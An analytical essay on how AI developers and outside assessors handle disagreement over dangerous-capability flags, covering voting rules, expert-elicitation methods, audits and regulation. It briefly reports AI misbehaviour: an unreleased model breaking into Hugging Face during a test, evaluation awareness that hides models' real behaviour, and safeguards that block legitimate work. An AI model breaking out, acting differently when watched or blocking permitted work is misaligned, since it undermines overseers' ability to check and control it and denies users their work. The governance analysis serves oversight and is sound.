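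The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected comments from outside experts, including Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield and Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London. All three supported the decision to halt. Baronchelli found it peculiar that anyone would debate it, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

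They disagreed about what should happen next. Barez saw real momentum for a slowdown and wanted independent oversight of such decisions. Newman-Griffis said slowing down wasn't the point and called for enforceable, government-led regulation. Baronchelli wanted companies to slow the deployment of systems with unaddressed risks while research continued.

The experts' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they hadn't seen the test results, and Baronchelli noted that the public information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. The experts also had nothing to lose from a delay.

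A lower standard of proof doesn't seem to have mattered much, because OpenAI was responding to bad behaviour it had observed, not to behaviour it couldn't rule out. It has since said, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that stricter requirements are slowing its releases, so it might have released the same model under its older rules. The decision went against the company's immediate commercial interest, which makes it more credible, but the delay was short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. None of this shows whether OpenAI's own staff agreed.

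Accounts from November suggest that many people inside the leading companies disagree with their management about the wider question of how fast AI should develop and whether people can keep control of it. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* summarises an Axios article that drew on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. The interviewees described a split over this question between rank-and-file researchers and executives. Some experts think people can stay in control even if the technology becomes much more capable. Others think it is already close to a critical threshold and that companies should pause training new models. Staff also accused management of putting the AI race ahead of safety.

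One source of the dispute is evaluation awareness, which also worried METR. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, had warned in September that it makes models' real behaviour harder to check. People who do and don't share that worry could vote the same way under a strict bar but differently under a looser one. The looser bar would then reveal a disagreement that already existed.

Disagreement may also lower the bar, because researchers who want a pause are asking their companies to act on weaker evidence than they now require. Someone who compared companies and found more disputes at those with low bars could easily mistake an effect of the disputes for their cause.

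These accounts are much too limited to show how common the disagreement is. They are second-hand, the people who talk to journalists are probably unhappier than their colleagues, and the interviewees weren't all judging the same model. Researchers and executives also weren't neatly divided, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down.

Executives have a financial reason to think a model is ready. After Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei promised not to yield to business pressure and said the company wouldn't speed up training and deployment until it was confident enough about safety and human control. Investors and staff could both support that statement and still disagree about how much confidence is enough.

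### Which disagreements become public

A precautionary decision usually comes with a public admission of doubt, which invites argument. Suppose a company's evaluators disagree on 20 of every 100 decisions, whether the bar for flagging a risk is strict or loose. Under the strict bar, the company publishes only confident verdicts, and outsiders learn of 2 of the 20 disagreements. Under the loose bar, it explains its doubts, and outsiders learn of 10. The public record would then show five times as many disputes under the loose bar, even though the evaluators disagreed equally often.

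The same problem affects comparisons between companies. Anthropic appears in most of these disputes, partly because it publishes so much about its mistakes and doubts. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. A company that publishes less might look united even if its staff disagree more.

Developers also choose when to disclose internal disagreement. Disclosure makes the company look thoughtful after a cautious decision but makes the verdict look shaky before a release. Anthropic disclosed the dispute over the August rating in a report that had settled on the higher rating. If the people who favoured "very low" had won, Anthropic might still have disclosed the dispute, but it would have had more reason not to.

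Rivalry also affects how outsiders judge these decisions. An AI analyst known as ChrisGPT told Axios that if other developers were slowing down and Anthropic didn't pause internally, Anthropic would most likely be the first to build artificial general intelligence. People who care mainly about who wins may welcome a flag on a competitor's model and object to the same flag on their own side's, even when both sides agree about the danger.

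Unspoken agreement is even harder to trace. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer receive the internal feedback on each Risk Report before they approve the report, and they pass the feedback on to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to demand an outside review, but it didn't ask for one of the August report. Its members may have been satisfied with the rating, or they may have had doubts that they didn't think warranted a formal review.

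## How scaling policies can act on a divided assessment

Scaling policies name who makes the final decision, but mostly leave those people to decide what to do when evaluators disagree. One of the few rules that deal with disagreement lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review.

### Current rules on doubt and dissent

Under Anthropic's current policy, staff experts draft each Risk Report and then ask colleagues to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. This feedback goes to the executives and then to the board and the Trust, so dissent can reach them, but only if somebody writes it down. The policy doesn't require a vote, a count of objections or a published summary of them. Staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy, but an employee who thinks the company followed its rules and still misjudged the danger has no breach to report.

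External reviewers face stricter rules and must say whether they dispute any of the report's key claims, and why. Anthropic selects the reviewers and the Trust approves them. They get the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it. Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, so the executives will normally have made their decision before the review is finished. Anthropic wants to move toward finishing reviews before the board and the Trust consider the report.

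Anthropic must also arrange a full review, even if no one requests it, when a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that readers need to judge the risk. The November declaration that Zinner examined was about future models, not the newest one, so two people who agree on the facts could still disagree about whether the report covers such a model. However, the policy also lists outside review among the company's plans for that threshold.

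OpenAI's 2025 framework has a formal step for unclear evidence. For each automated test, the company sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that a model may have reached a dangerous level. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which might include expert red-teaming, a laboratory study or outside testing. If the group can't agree, its chair decides.

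OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's chair and members and can act without them. The framework states that the group can't "filibuster". A board committee can review the leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI documents the group's recommendation and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, but the framework doesn't require a record of who disagreed. OpenAI also decides when a model needs outside evaluation.

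OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, adds that OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. It says OpenAI did this "out of an abundance of caution", but doesn't commit the company to doing it again. Google DeepMind handles doubt with the separate alert thresholds described earlier.

OpenAI's rules may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company no longer thinks its framework fits the systems it is building. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues, and said the company was working on a framework to codify this. It is also unclear how much the team behind the assessments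 has changed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, while OpenAI says it remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI specifies how many evaluators must object before the company raises a flag. That number matters a great deal.

### Combining five verdicts

Suppose five evaluators judge each model, and each flags 60% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. The table shows how the group performs as the number of flags the developer requires rises from one to five. In the middle two columns, the evaluators make mistakes independently. In the last two, all five give the same verdict half the time, perhaps because they relied on the same test, and judge independently the other half.

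| Flags needed | Dangerous models caught | Safe models flagged | Caught, with shared errors | Flagged, with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 41% | 79% | 25% |
| 2 | 91% | 8% | 76% | 9% |
| 3 | 68% | 0.9% | 64% | 5% |
| 4 | 34% | 0.05% | 47% | 5% |
| 5 | 8% | 0.001% | 34% | 5% |

In the top row, all five evaluators miss a dangerous model with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%, and all five correctly clear a safe one with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

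If the evaluators are independent, a majority rule catches 68% of dangerous models and flags 0.9% of safe ones, compared with 60% and 10% for a single evaluator. Requiring only two flags catches 91% of dangerous models, with a false alarm rate still slightly below a single evaluator's, so a cautious developer doesn't have to let one person's vote decide.

A single flag can be reassuring, because the other four evaluators didn't object. If 10% of models are dangerous, a model with exactly one flag has only a 2.5% chance of being dangerous. With two flags the chance is 26%, and with three it is 83%. By the bar described earlier, acting on one flag makes sense only if a miss is at least 38 times as bad as a false alarm. For two flags, a miss only has to be about three times as bad.

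Shared errors weaken both of the obvious rules. If one flag is enough, the group catches 79% of dangerous models instead of 99%, because extra evaluators add nothing when they all repeat the same mistake. For the same reason, shared errors also reduce false alarms with this rule. Under a majority rule, they make false alarms about six times as common and lower the catch rate from 68% to 64%.

Shared errors also make unanimity much less convincing. Five independent flags would raise the chance of danger from 10% to 99.9%. With the shared errors in this example, five flags raise it only to 43%, because the evaluators may all have made the same mistake. A three-to-two vote for a flag would be stronger evidence, at 83%, because a split shows that the evaluators weren't all copying each other. Real overlap is messier than this, but a developer should still find out why its evaluators agree before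 relying on their agreement. If several teams used the same saturated test, their results are closer to one evaluation than to several.

### Averaging probabilities

A vote doesn't record how sure each evaluator is. A developer could instead ask each evaluator for the probability that the model is dangerous and flag the model if the average is above the threshold.

Suppose the five answers are 2%, 5%, 5%, 8% and 60%, and the bar is 10%. Only one evaluator is above the bar, so a majority vote wouldn't raise a flag, but the average is 16%, so averaging would. If instead three evaluators say 12% and two say 1%, a majority vote would raise a flag, but averaging wouldn't, because the average is 7.6%.

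The method of averaging matters too. The median of the first five answers is 5%. Another common method converts the probabilities to odds, multiplies them together and takes the fifth root, which gives a probability of about 8.6%. Only the ordinary average raises a flag, so a developer that chooses the method after seeing the answers can choose whether to raise one.

Averaging also goes wrong when evaluators have seen different evidence. Suppose five evaluators start at 10%, and each then finds something that raises their own estimate to 30%. The group's estimate should be 30% if they all found the same thing, but about 99% if they found five independent things. The average is 30% in both cases. Evaluators should therefore share their evidence before combining their estimates, but they should write down a first estimate before talking, because the discussion will otherwise create some of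 the shared errors in the table.

The ordinary average is also easy to manipulate. If four people say 2%, a fifth can push the average over a 10% bar by claiming anything above 42%. The median is harder to manipulate, since three of the five would have to exaggerate, but it also ignores a lone evaluator who has found a real problem. No formula can distinguish exaggeration from a real finding. If the person at 60% has a working attack that colleagues can rerun, the colleagues should rerun it instead of averaging that person's estimate with the others.

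### Cheap responses first

A developer can set different rules for different responses. It could add monitoring, restrict access or tighten security after one or two flags, but delay a release only after a majority vote or a confirming test. With five independent evaluators, requiring one flag for monitoring and three for a delay would lead to extra monitoring for 99% of dangerous models while delaying only 0.9% of safe ones.

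Allowing a milder response, such as monitoring, could also reduce disagreement, because someone who thinks a delay would be excessive could oppose it and still support monitoring, without having to argue that the evidence is weak. Anthropic's policy leaves room for such a step, saying it might make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards.

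OpenAI already applies a similar rule on a small scale. Its monitoring system alerts three teams when it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary during training. OpenAI says it expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing when in doubt is reasonable here because a mistaken pause wastes some computing time and is easy to reverse. The same default would be much harder to defend for a product launch.

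Safeguards that take few resources also protect against bad forecasts. During a test in summer 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI wasn't running its monitoring on that model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. If a developer monitors only the models it expects to be dangerous, it won't be monitoring a dangerous model that it underestimated.

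The Astra case shows how hard it can be to start with the less disruptive measures. OpenAI announced that on 7 August it had tightened its security controls, extended monitoring and paused activities that didn't yet meet the new standard. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI reports that the run restarted on 28 August, four days before the company announced that Astra did have the Critical capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) dates the release to 3 September.

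OpenAI therefore took its most disruptive measures while it was still unsure of the danger, and relaxed some of them just before confirming it. This was defensible, because the company didn't have adequate safeguards ready in early August and had built them by the end of the month. Some of the delay was also a response to the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra wasn't involved. But a graded response works only if the less disruptive safeguards already exist and are good enough to rely on while testing continues. If training the model is itself dangerous, a pause may be the only safe first step.

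The main objection to low-effort early responses is alarm fatigue. If 10 of every 100 models are dangerous and one flag is enough to trigger a response, the independent evaluators in the table will flag about 47 models, 37 of them safe. Staff who keep seeing false alarms will start to dismiss alarms. Requiring two flags reduces the total to about 16, seven of them safe, but misses about one of the 10 dangerous models.

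Fatigue affects users as well. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A safeguard that places little burden on the developer can place a heavy one on a researcher whose project it keeps interrupting. Before calling a response low-burden, a developer should count both burdens and publish how often its safeguards stop legitimate work.

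A company's most drastic responses may not come from a flag. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay on 30 November, less than three weeks after Anthropic declared that its research threshold had been met. Anthropic had made clear in April that it could pause whenever it thought a pause was appropriate, even if its policy didn't require one. That freedom is useful in an emergency, but outsiders can't predict when the company will use it or what would end the pause.

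### A separate label for provisional flags

A developer could also give a provisional flag a different name from a finding. OpenAI came close to this with Astra when it moved from "cannot rule out" in August to a finding in September. Readers could see that the evidence had changed, which they couldn't have done if OpenAI had called the model Critical from the start.

A label such as "provisional: not ruled out" would also make votes easier to interpret. An evaluator could support it without claiming that the model is dangerous, and a colleague who wants proof of danger could accept it without giving up that standard. Some apparent disagreements would disappear, because one evaluator was judging whether danger had been ruled out and the other whether it had been proven.

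A policy has to settle which obligations come with a provisional flag. As the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed, developers may avoid the flag if it brings the same obligations as a finding that the model has the capability. But if it brings fewer, they have a reason to leave dangerous models under it. The policy should therefore list the obligations for each label before any model gets one. It could immediately require the safeguards that protect the public and postpone those that matter only if the capability is real.

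A second label also gives evaluators a second line to argue about, which is worthwhile only if the two labels lead to different actions.

### Flags that expire

To stop a developer from leaving a model under a provisional label, a policy can set a deadline and name the evidence that would settle the question. For Tern, the hypothetical model with a threshold of a 30-point gain, the flag might last six months. The developer would lift it if a larger trial put the whole 95% range below 30 points, and turn it into a finding if the whole range was above 30. The earlier version of the trial with 800 novices gave a range of about 14 to 26 points, so the developer would lift the flag.

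Naming the evidence in advance also means evaluators have to agree on what a result would mean before they know whether they'll like it. This wouldn't persuade someone who thinks trials on volunteers reveal little about real attackers, but that person would have to object at the start, when there is still time to design a better test.

OpenAI already does something similar when it accepts a model's remaining risk. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* requires a written justification that includes foreseeable conditions under which the justification might stop holding. A provisional flag needs such conditions for a warning rather than a clearance. Anthropic's provisional safeguards for Claude Opus 4 had no end date.

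If the deadline passes without an answer, the policy should keep the safeguards in place and require the developer to explain publicly why the evidence is missing and set a new date. Letting the flag lapse would allow the developer to get rid of it by not testing, while automatically turning it into a finding would make the developer publish claims of danger that it has no new evidence for.

The objection is that a developer might renew the flag every six months until the model is obsolete, then do the same with its successor. A policy could allow the people who raised the flag to renew it once and require someone else, such as the board or an outside reviewer, to approve any further renewals. It could also apply the unanswered question to the next model, so that releasing a successor doesn't restart the process.

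Deadlines can also make the evidence worse. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month interval ended, and said the extra time had improved the tests. It then extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed work. The right deadline depends on the danger, because some dangers take longer to test. OpenAI needed only 25 days to settle the question about Astra because a working attack is quick to check. A laboratory trial can take most of a year to plan, run and analyse, so a one-month deadline for a biological flag would lead to either a renewal or a bad trial.

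### Disagreement as a reason to test more

Disagreement can also be useful information. In the example with five independent evaluators, a three-to-two split in either direction happens for 58% of dangerous models but only 8% of safe ones. If 10% of all models are dangerous, a model that splits the panel this way has about a 44% chance of being one of them. A developer that treated a close vote as a clean pass would be ignoring a strong warning. This reading of a split assumes that evaluators miss dangers more often than they raise false alarms. If false alarms were more common, a split would be more reassuring.

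A policy could require further tests whenever the vote is close or the probabilities are far apart. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can already ask for a deep dive, but the framework does not require one when the group's members disagree.

More testing helps only if a result could change an evaluator's vote, so the developer could first ask each evaluator which result would do that. If one says "a working attack" and another says "no working attack after two weeks of expert effort", the developer knows which test to run. If both say that no result would matter, they probably disagree about the consequences of a wrong decision or about the standard of proof. Further testing would then waste time, and the decision should go to whoever is responsible for setting the threshold.

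The main objection to requiring more tests when evaluators disagree is that people can dissent strategically. Anyone who wants to delay a release only has to disagree. If the model stays in use while testing continues, someone who opposes safeguards can also delay them by disputing every flag and asking for another study.

OpenAI's rule against filibusters prevents the first problem by letting the leadership override everybody, even evaluators with good reasons. A less drastic solution is to limit the extra testing to a fixed period and keep the less burdensome safeguards running throughout, so that neither side would gain much from stalling. Evaluators could also have to record their probability estimates, their reasons and the evidence that would change their minds. They could still dissent insincerely, but those who repeatedly make confident claims that turn out to be wrong will lose influence.

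Employees may hesitate to put their names to a written dissent that their managers dislike. The developer could give the board the names and publish only the numbers and the reasons.

### Fixed numbers or judgement

All these options raise the question of how much a policy should settle in advance. A fixed number is attractive because people who disagree about danger can still agree on whether a score exceeds it. It also makes it harder for a company to change the threshold when a profitable model is about to cross it. A policy that relies more on judgement commits the company to less. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

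Anthropic stopped using fixed tests when it changed its policy in October 2024. It argued that tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or be stricter than the real danger warrants. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

The results since then largely support this. If Anthropic had followed its preset thresholds mechanically, it could have cleared Claude Opus 4 on the planning trial alone and failed to clear Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.012. Those thresholds were badly chosen, but nobody has shown how to choose good ones for abilities that no model has yet had.

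Relying on judgement has hardly worked better. By February 2026, Anthropic admitted that ruling out its threshold for automated research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It got around this by promising a sabotage report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. People can disagree about what counts as "clearly more capable", but Anthropic's staff could usually settle that question, whereas they couldn't settle whether a model could replace a researcher.

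OpenAI notes that some tests can help rule a capability out but can't show that a model has it. A fixed score is therefore a sensible trigger for closer study and for safeguards that take little effort, where a mistake does little damage, but a poor reason to declare a model dangerous or stop a release.

A policy could also set fixed numbers for its procedure instead of for test scores. It might require that the less burdensome safeguards start when two of five evaluators raise a flag, that a provisional flag lasts six months, and that executives who overrule a majority publish their reasons. These rules would still apply after models saturate a test. They let evaluators use whatever evidence they find convincing and limit what the company can do with a result it dislikes.

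The weak point is the choice of evaluators, because different groups can make different predictions, as the virologists and superforecasters did. A rule of two flags out of five does little to constrain a company that chooses the five after seeing the early results. The company would have to choose them beforehand and have someone else approve the list, just as the Trust already approves Anthropic's outside reviewers.

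## How third-party assessors can measure and report disagreement

Disagreement among evaluators reveals little unless each of them writes down an answer before the group settles on a joint one. Third-party assessors are well placed to collect these answers because they have no product to release. But they too usually publish a single conclusion. METR, for example, gives each claim one grade on behalf of the whole organisation. Researchers have spent decades developing ways to gather expert judgement that preserve individual answers, and assessors could easily adopt them.

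### The Delphi and IDEA procedures

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, designed the Delphi technique in the 1950s to get better forecasts from experts than ordinary meetings produce. Panellists answer a questionnaire privately. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, sometimes with the reasons behind them, and the panellists answer again. After two or three rounds, the facilitator takes the average or median as the group's forecast. Since nobody knows whose answer is whose, panellists can disagree with a senior colleague or change their minds without embarrassment.

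The IDEA procedure, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", adds a conversation between the experts. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) describes a version in which each expert first studies the question alone and gives a best guess, a lower and an upper bound, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two. The facilitator shows the group all the estimates without names. The experts then question each other's evidence and clear up different readings of the question, but they don't have to agree. Finally, each gives a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages these.

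Discussion works only if people bring up what they know. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) note in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* that group members tend to discuss the information they share and hold back what only they have. An assessor could counter this by asking everyone, before the discussion, to list any evidence the others may not have seen, such as a private demonstration or an unpublished transcript.

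Under either procedure, all 16 people in Anthropic's survey on Claude Opus 4.6, not only the five it contacted again, would have seen the anonymous answers and had a chance to revise their own in private. Anthropic could then have published both rounds of answers.

### Accuracy and false consensus

Delphi has a fairly good record. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, counted five studies in which Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary meetings and one in which they were less accurate. They also counted 12 studies in which Delphi groups were more accurate than the average of answers from people who never interacted, and two in which they were less accurate. However, only five of those 12 studies found a significant improvement, and two of those five may have used the same data. Many panellists in Delphi research were students rather than experts.

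Delphi panellists' answers usually move closer together over the rounds, but this doesn't show that they are becoming more accurate. *Delphi Critique*, an early attack on the technique, criticized it for "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". A 1996 experiment by Rowe and Wright gives this criticism some support. Panellists who saw only the group's averages changed their forecasts more than those who saw only their colleagues' reasons, but their changes didn't tend to improve accuracy. When panellists who saw reasons changed their forecasts, they usually moved closer to the correct answer.

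Assessors should exchange reasons as well as numbers. They should also stop when people have good grounds for differing, since Rowe and Wright warn against adding more rounds to force a consensus. Anonymity helps, but Bolger and Wright argue in *Improving the Delphi process* that some pressure to conform remains, and that a panellist's confidence may reflect status instead of expertise.

Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA on 76 people in eight groups, who predicted things like starfish numbers and water temperatures on the Great Barrier Reef. Fifty-eight people completed both rounds. Of the 44 who changed a best guess after the discussion, 36 became more accurate overall. Six of the eight groups had final averages that were more accurate than three quarters of the individuals. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted who would do well, and groups of five to nine did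 about as well as all 58 people combined. An assessor may therefore need only a small panel, but shouldn't choose its members on experience alone.

Some of the improvement came from fixing misunderstandings. One participant had entered 60 for a starfish count and corrected it to 0.6, and another had placed the reef near the wrong town. Two of the 14 questions were ambiguous even though the researchers had worked hard on the wording. This makes it more plausible that some of Anthropic's staff misread the survey question. Hemming and colleagues saw little sign of groupthink, since people mostly kept their first estimates. But the study had no control group, so people may have improved simply because they thought about the questions twice.

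In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023), five groups of five people judged whether 25 published social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. The average prediction was on the right side of 50% for 21 of the 25. After discussion, 254 individual judgements improved, 121 got worse and 250 stayed the same. Nearly a third of the changes were for the worse, which is a good reason to keep the first answers instead of overwriting them.

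The researchers could check the answers in all of these tests. A risk flag may never have an answer to check, so the accuracy results apply only partly. Assessors could add a few related questions that will have answers, such as how many novices will succeed in the next laboratory trial. That would show whose predictions are reliable on such questions. However, the forecasters Parry and colleagues studied could predict a trial well and still disagree widely about the risk of an outbreak.

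Publishing both rounds would also help readers spot false consensus. Suppose five assessors give probabilities between 2% and 60% before they talk, and between 8% and 15% afterward. If the assessor at 60% had misread the threshold, the group has learned something. If nobody can name a corrected mistake or new evidence, the assessors may just have moved toward the middle, and the first round is probably a better record of how much they disagree.

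### What a useful report contains

When assessors disagree, their report should give each assessor's probability that the model is over the threshold, the evidence each one saw, the point they disagree on, and the result that would change each one's mind. It should also quote the exact question they answered and state each assessor's bar for raising a flag, so that readers can tell whether they disagree about the model or about how much risk to accept. The report can identify assessors by letter instead of name if they fear pressure.

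For example, the trial of the hypothetical model Tern measured a gain of 20 percentage points in novices' success rate, below the threshold of 30. Ines and Paul, from the earlier examples, now have a colleague, Ruth.

| | Ines | Paul | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Tern is over the threshold | 5% | 30% | 30% |
| Flags a model when the chance is above | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Vote | No flag | Flag | No flag |
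| Evidence seen | Trial results | Trial results and session logs | Trial results and session logs |
| Main reason | The measured gain was well below 30 points | The logs show volunteers using Tern badly, so trained users would gain more | Agrees with Paul about Tern, but thinks the filters would block too much honest research |
| Would change their vote | A repeat with trained users that finds a gain near 30 points | The same repeat, if the gain is still near 20 points | Filters that block half as much honest research |

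Ines and Paul agree about how much risk is acceptable but disagree about the facts, while Paul and Ruth agree about the facts but disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Ines and Ruth disagree about both but vote the same way, so a report that published only the votes would make them appear to agree.

The two-to-one vote against a flag is misleading in another way. Two of the three assessors put the chance at 30%, and two of the three think anything over 10% deserves a flag. A developer that took the majority view on each question would flag Tern, although most of the panel voted not to. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. No way of counting the answers removes it, so the report should give the assessors' answers to both questions as well as the vote.

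Based on the table, Ines should next read the session logs, which takes an afternoon. If her estimate then rises above 10%, the vote becomes two to one for a flag. If it doesn't, the experiment is probably worth running, since she and Paul have both already named it.

Ruth's disagreement with Paul should be reported differently. Her bar of 40% means, by the earlier formula, that she thinks a miss is only one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. If the developer halved the harm that the filters do to honest research, her bar would fall to 25% and she would vote for a flag without changing her mind about Tern. Assessors have no special authority on how much risk the public should accept, so a report should present Ruth's bar as a value judgement for a board or regulator to consider, not as a finding about the model.

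Publishing probabilities would also let readers try other bars. If all three assessors used Ruth's 40%, none would flag Tern, so no pairs would disagree. If all three used 10%, two of the three pairs would disagree. At 1%, all three would flag Tern, and again no pairs would disagree. With a few years of such reports, researchers could measure directly whether a lower bar widens disagreement among the same people judging the same models.

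A single consensus index is a poor substitute for these numbers, because two assessors could choose different indices and report different levels of consensus from identical answers. *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research* compares nine such indices, including pairwise agreement and two versions of kappa.

People find small probabilities hard to judge, so Rowe and Wright recommend asking for frequencies instead. An assessor might ask, "Of 100 models with results like these, how many would be over the threshold?" They also suggest checking that a person's probabilities for an event and for its opposite add up to 100%.

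### Public evidence or confidential audits

All this assumes that assessors have enough evidence to form a view, and people who work on outside assessment disagree about whether they do. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" companies' safety claims. Cotra, who works at METR, is writing about loss of control, the risk that AI systems escape human direction. There are no settled methods for measuring that risk, and companies' claims about it are too vague for anyone to confirm or disprove. Cotra thinks assessors should act more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the danger and finding ways to test them.

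Assessors should then publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. This would let companies copy safety methods that work for their competitors, which they rarely get to discuss privately. Scientists outside the industry, who gain much less from fast development, could join the argument about standards. Readers could also tell which assessors had done a good job, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

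Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publishing evidence can't be enough, because companies have good reasons to keep many details secret and it takes an expert to interpret the rest. Other industries deal with this by letting independent auditors see confidential material and publish their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to check companies' claims in this way and to judge the companies' practices against their own policies, the law and industry best practice.

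Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far readers can trust an audit. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They say the top two aren't yet feasible. Each finding would come with a list of the assumptions it depends on and would lapse when one of them stopped being true.

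The two positions are closer than they sound. Cotra accepts that assessors will have to redact some material, and says METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in described its methods but left out its prompts and code. Three of the auditing proposal's many authors are from METR, although they may not endorse all of it.

Whether an auditor's confidential verdict is enough depends on the claim. An auditor with access to a company's systems could have checked whether Anthropic's biological filters were running on its contractor platforms, and outsiders could have trusted the answer without seeing the logs. A confidential verdict is less useful for a claim like "We can rule out this capability", because it would hide the judgement that another auditor might dispute. METR and Anthropic disagreed about such claims even when they had much the same evidence. Cotra's case for publishing the evidence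 is stronger for these claims.

Cotra's approach would probably make disagreement more visible, because more people could form an opinion. A formal audit could reduce disagreement by giving every auditor the same standard, but only where someone has written one precise enough to apply. METR has begun to publish suggested methods. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* covers, for example, how to analyse whether AI agents inside a company could do serious harm undetected.

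### What developers do with the findings

A careful report achieves little if the developer can ignore it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examined 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and independent organisations. Of the 1,120 findings in these reports, 211 were adverse findings about a particular model or developer that might indicate a safety hazard. The researchers classed 179 as significant risks. For 154 of those (86%), they found no public record of the company making a specific and proportionate response, such as a new safeguard, and linking it to the finding.

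Companies may have fixed some of the 86% of problems that had no documented response, because the count would miss a developer that fixed a flaw quietly or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator. The figure is better evidence that outsiders can't tell what companies do with findings than that companies ignore them. Governments didn't make up for the lack of documented company responses, since the researchers found a policy response to 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those involved binding action.

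The Belfer Center study suggests borrowing formal procedures for response and follow-up from industries such as drugs and transport. When assessors disagree, the developer could be required to answer each dissenting point in writing by a fixed date. It might accept the point, run the test the dissenter named, or explain why it disagrees. Without this requirement, a developer can always excuse doing nothing by saying that the experts are divided.

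### Independence, access and time

Two outside opinions may be less independent than they appear. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. The same outside organisations appeared repeatedly across developers, and some received money from the developers they helped to evaluate. Their other funding came from a small group of sources. A report should therefore name each assessor's funders.

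A report should also describe each assessor's access, including the model version and the time allowed for testing. *Audit Cards* (2025) argues that evaluation results need this kind of context because evaluations differ in rigour and never happen in isolation. Brundage and colleagues add that developers usually grant private access under one-off contracts, whose terms are rarely public, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. They want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people moving between auditing and industry jobs.

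Collecting opinions takes less time than testing models. Wintle and colleagues' groups spent about half an hour on each claim, split between private reading and discussion. The reef study took five weeks by email, but Hemming and colleagues thought a two-day workshop could do the same job. An assessor who has already spent weeks on tests could fit in a structured discussion. If the developer allows only a few days in total, the discussion will mostly document how little the assessors know.

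### What current rules require

California's SB 53, the law behind the published safety policies and fines described at the start, doesn't require outside assessment, but a large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also report how much outside evaluators took part. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as relying on companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

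Developers can sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign agree to have qualified, independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. They are exempt if, for instance, a model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process, or if they have searched properly and can't find a qualified evaluator.

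In the United States, six companies have also made voluntary commitments under an accord with the White House. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that followed in December. By 31 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety-monitoring team and announce a timeline for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later, and each company aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

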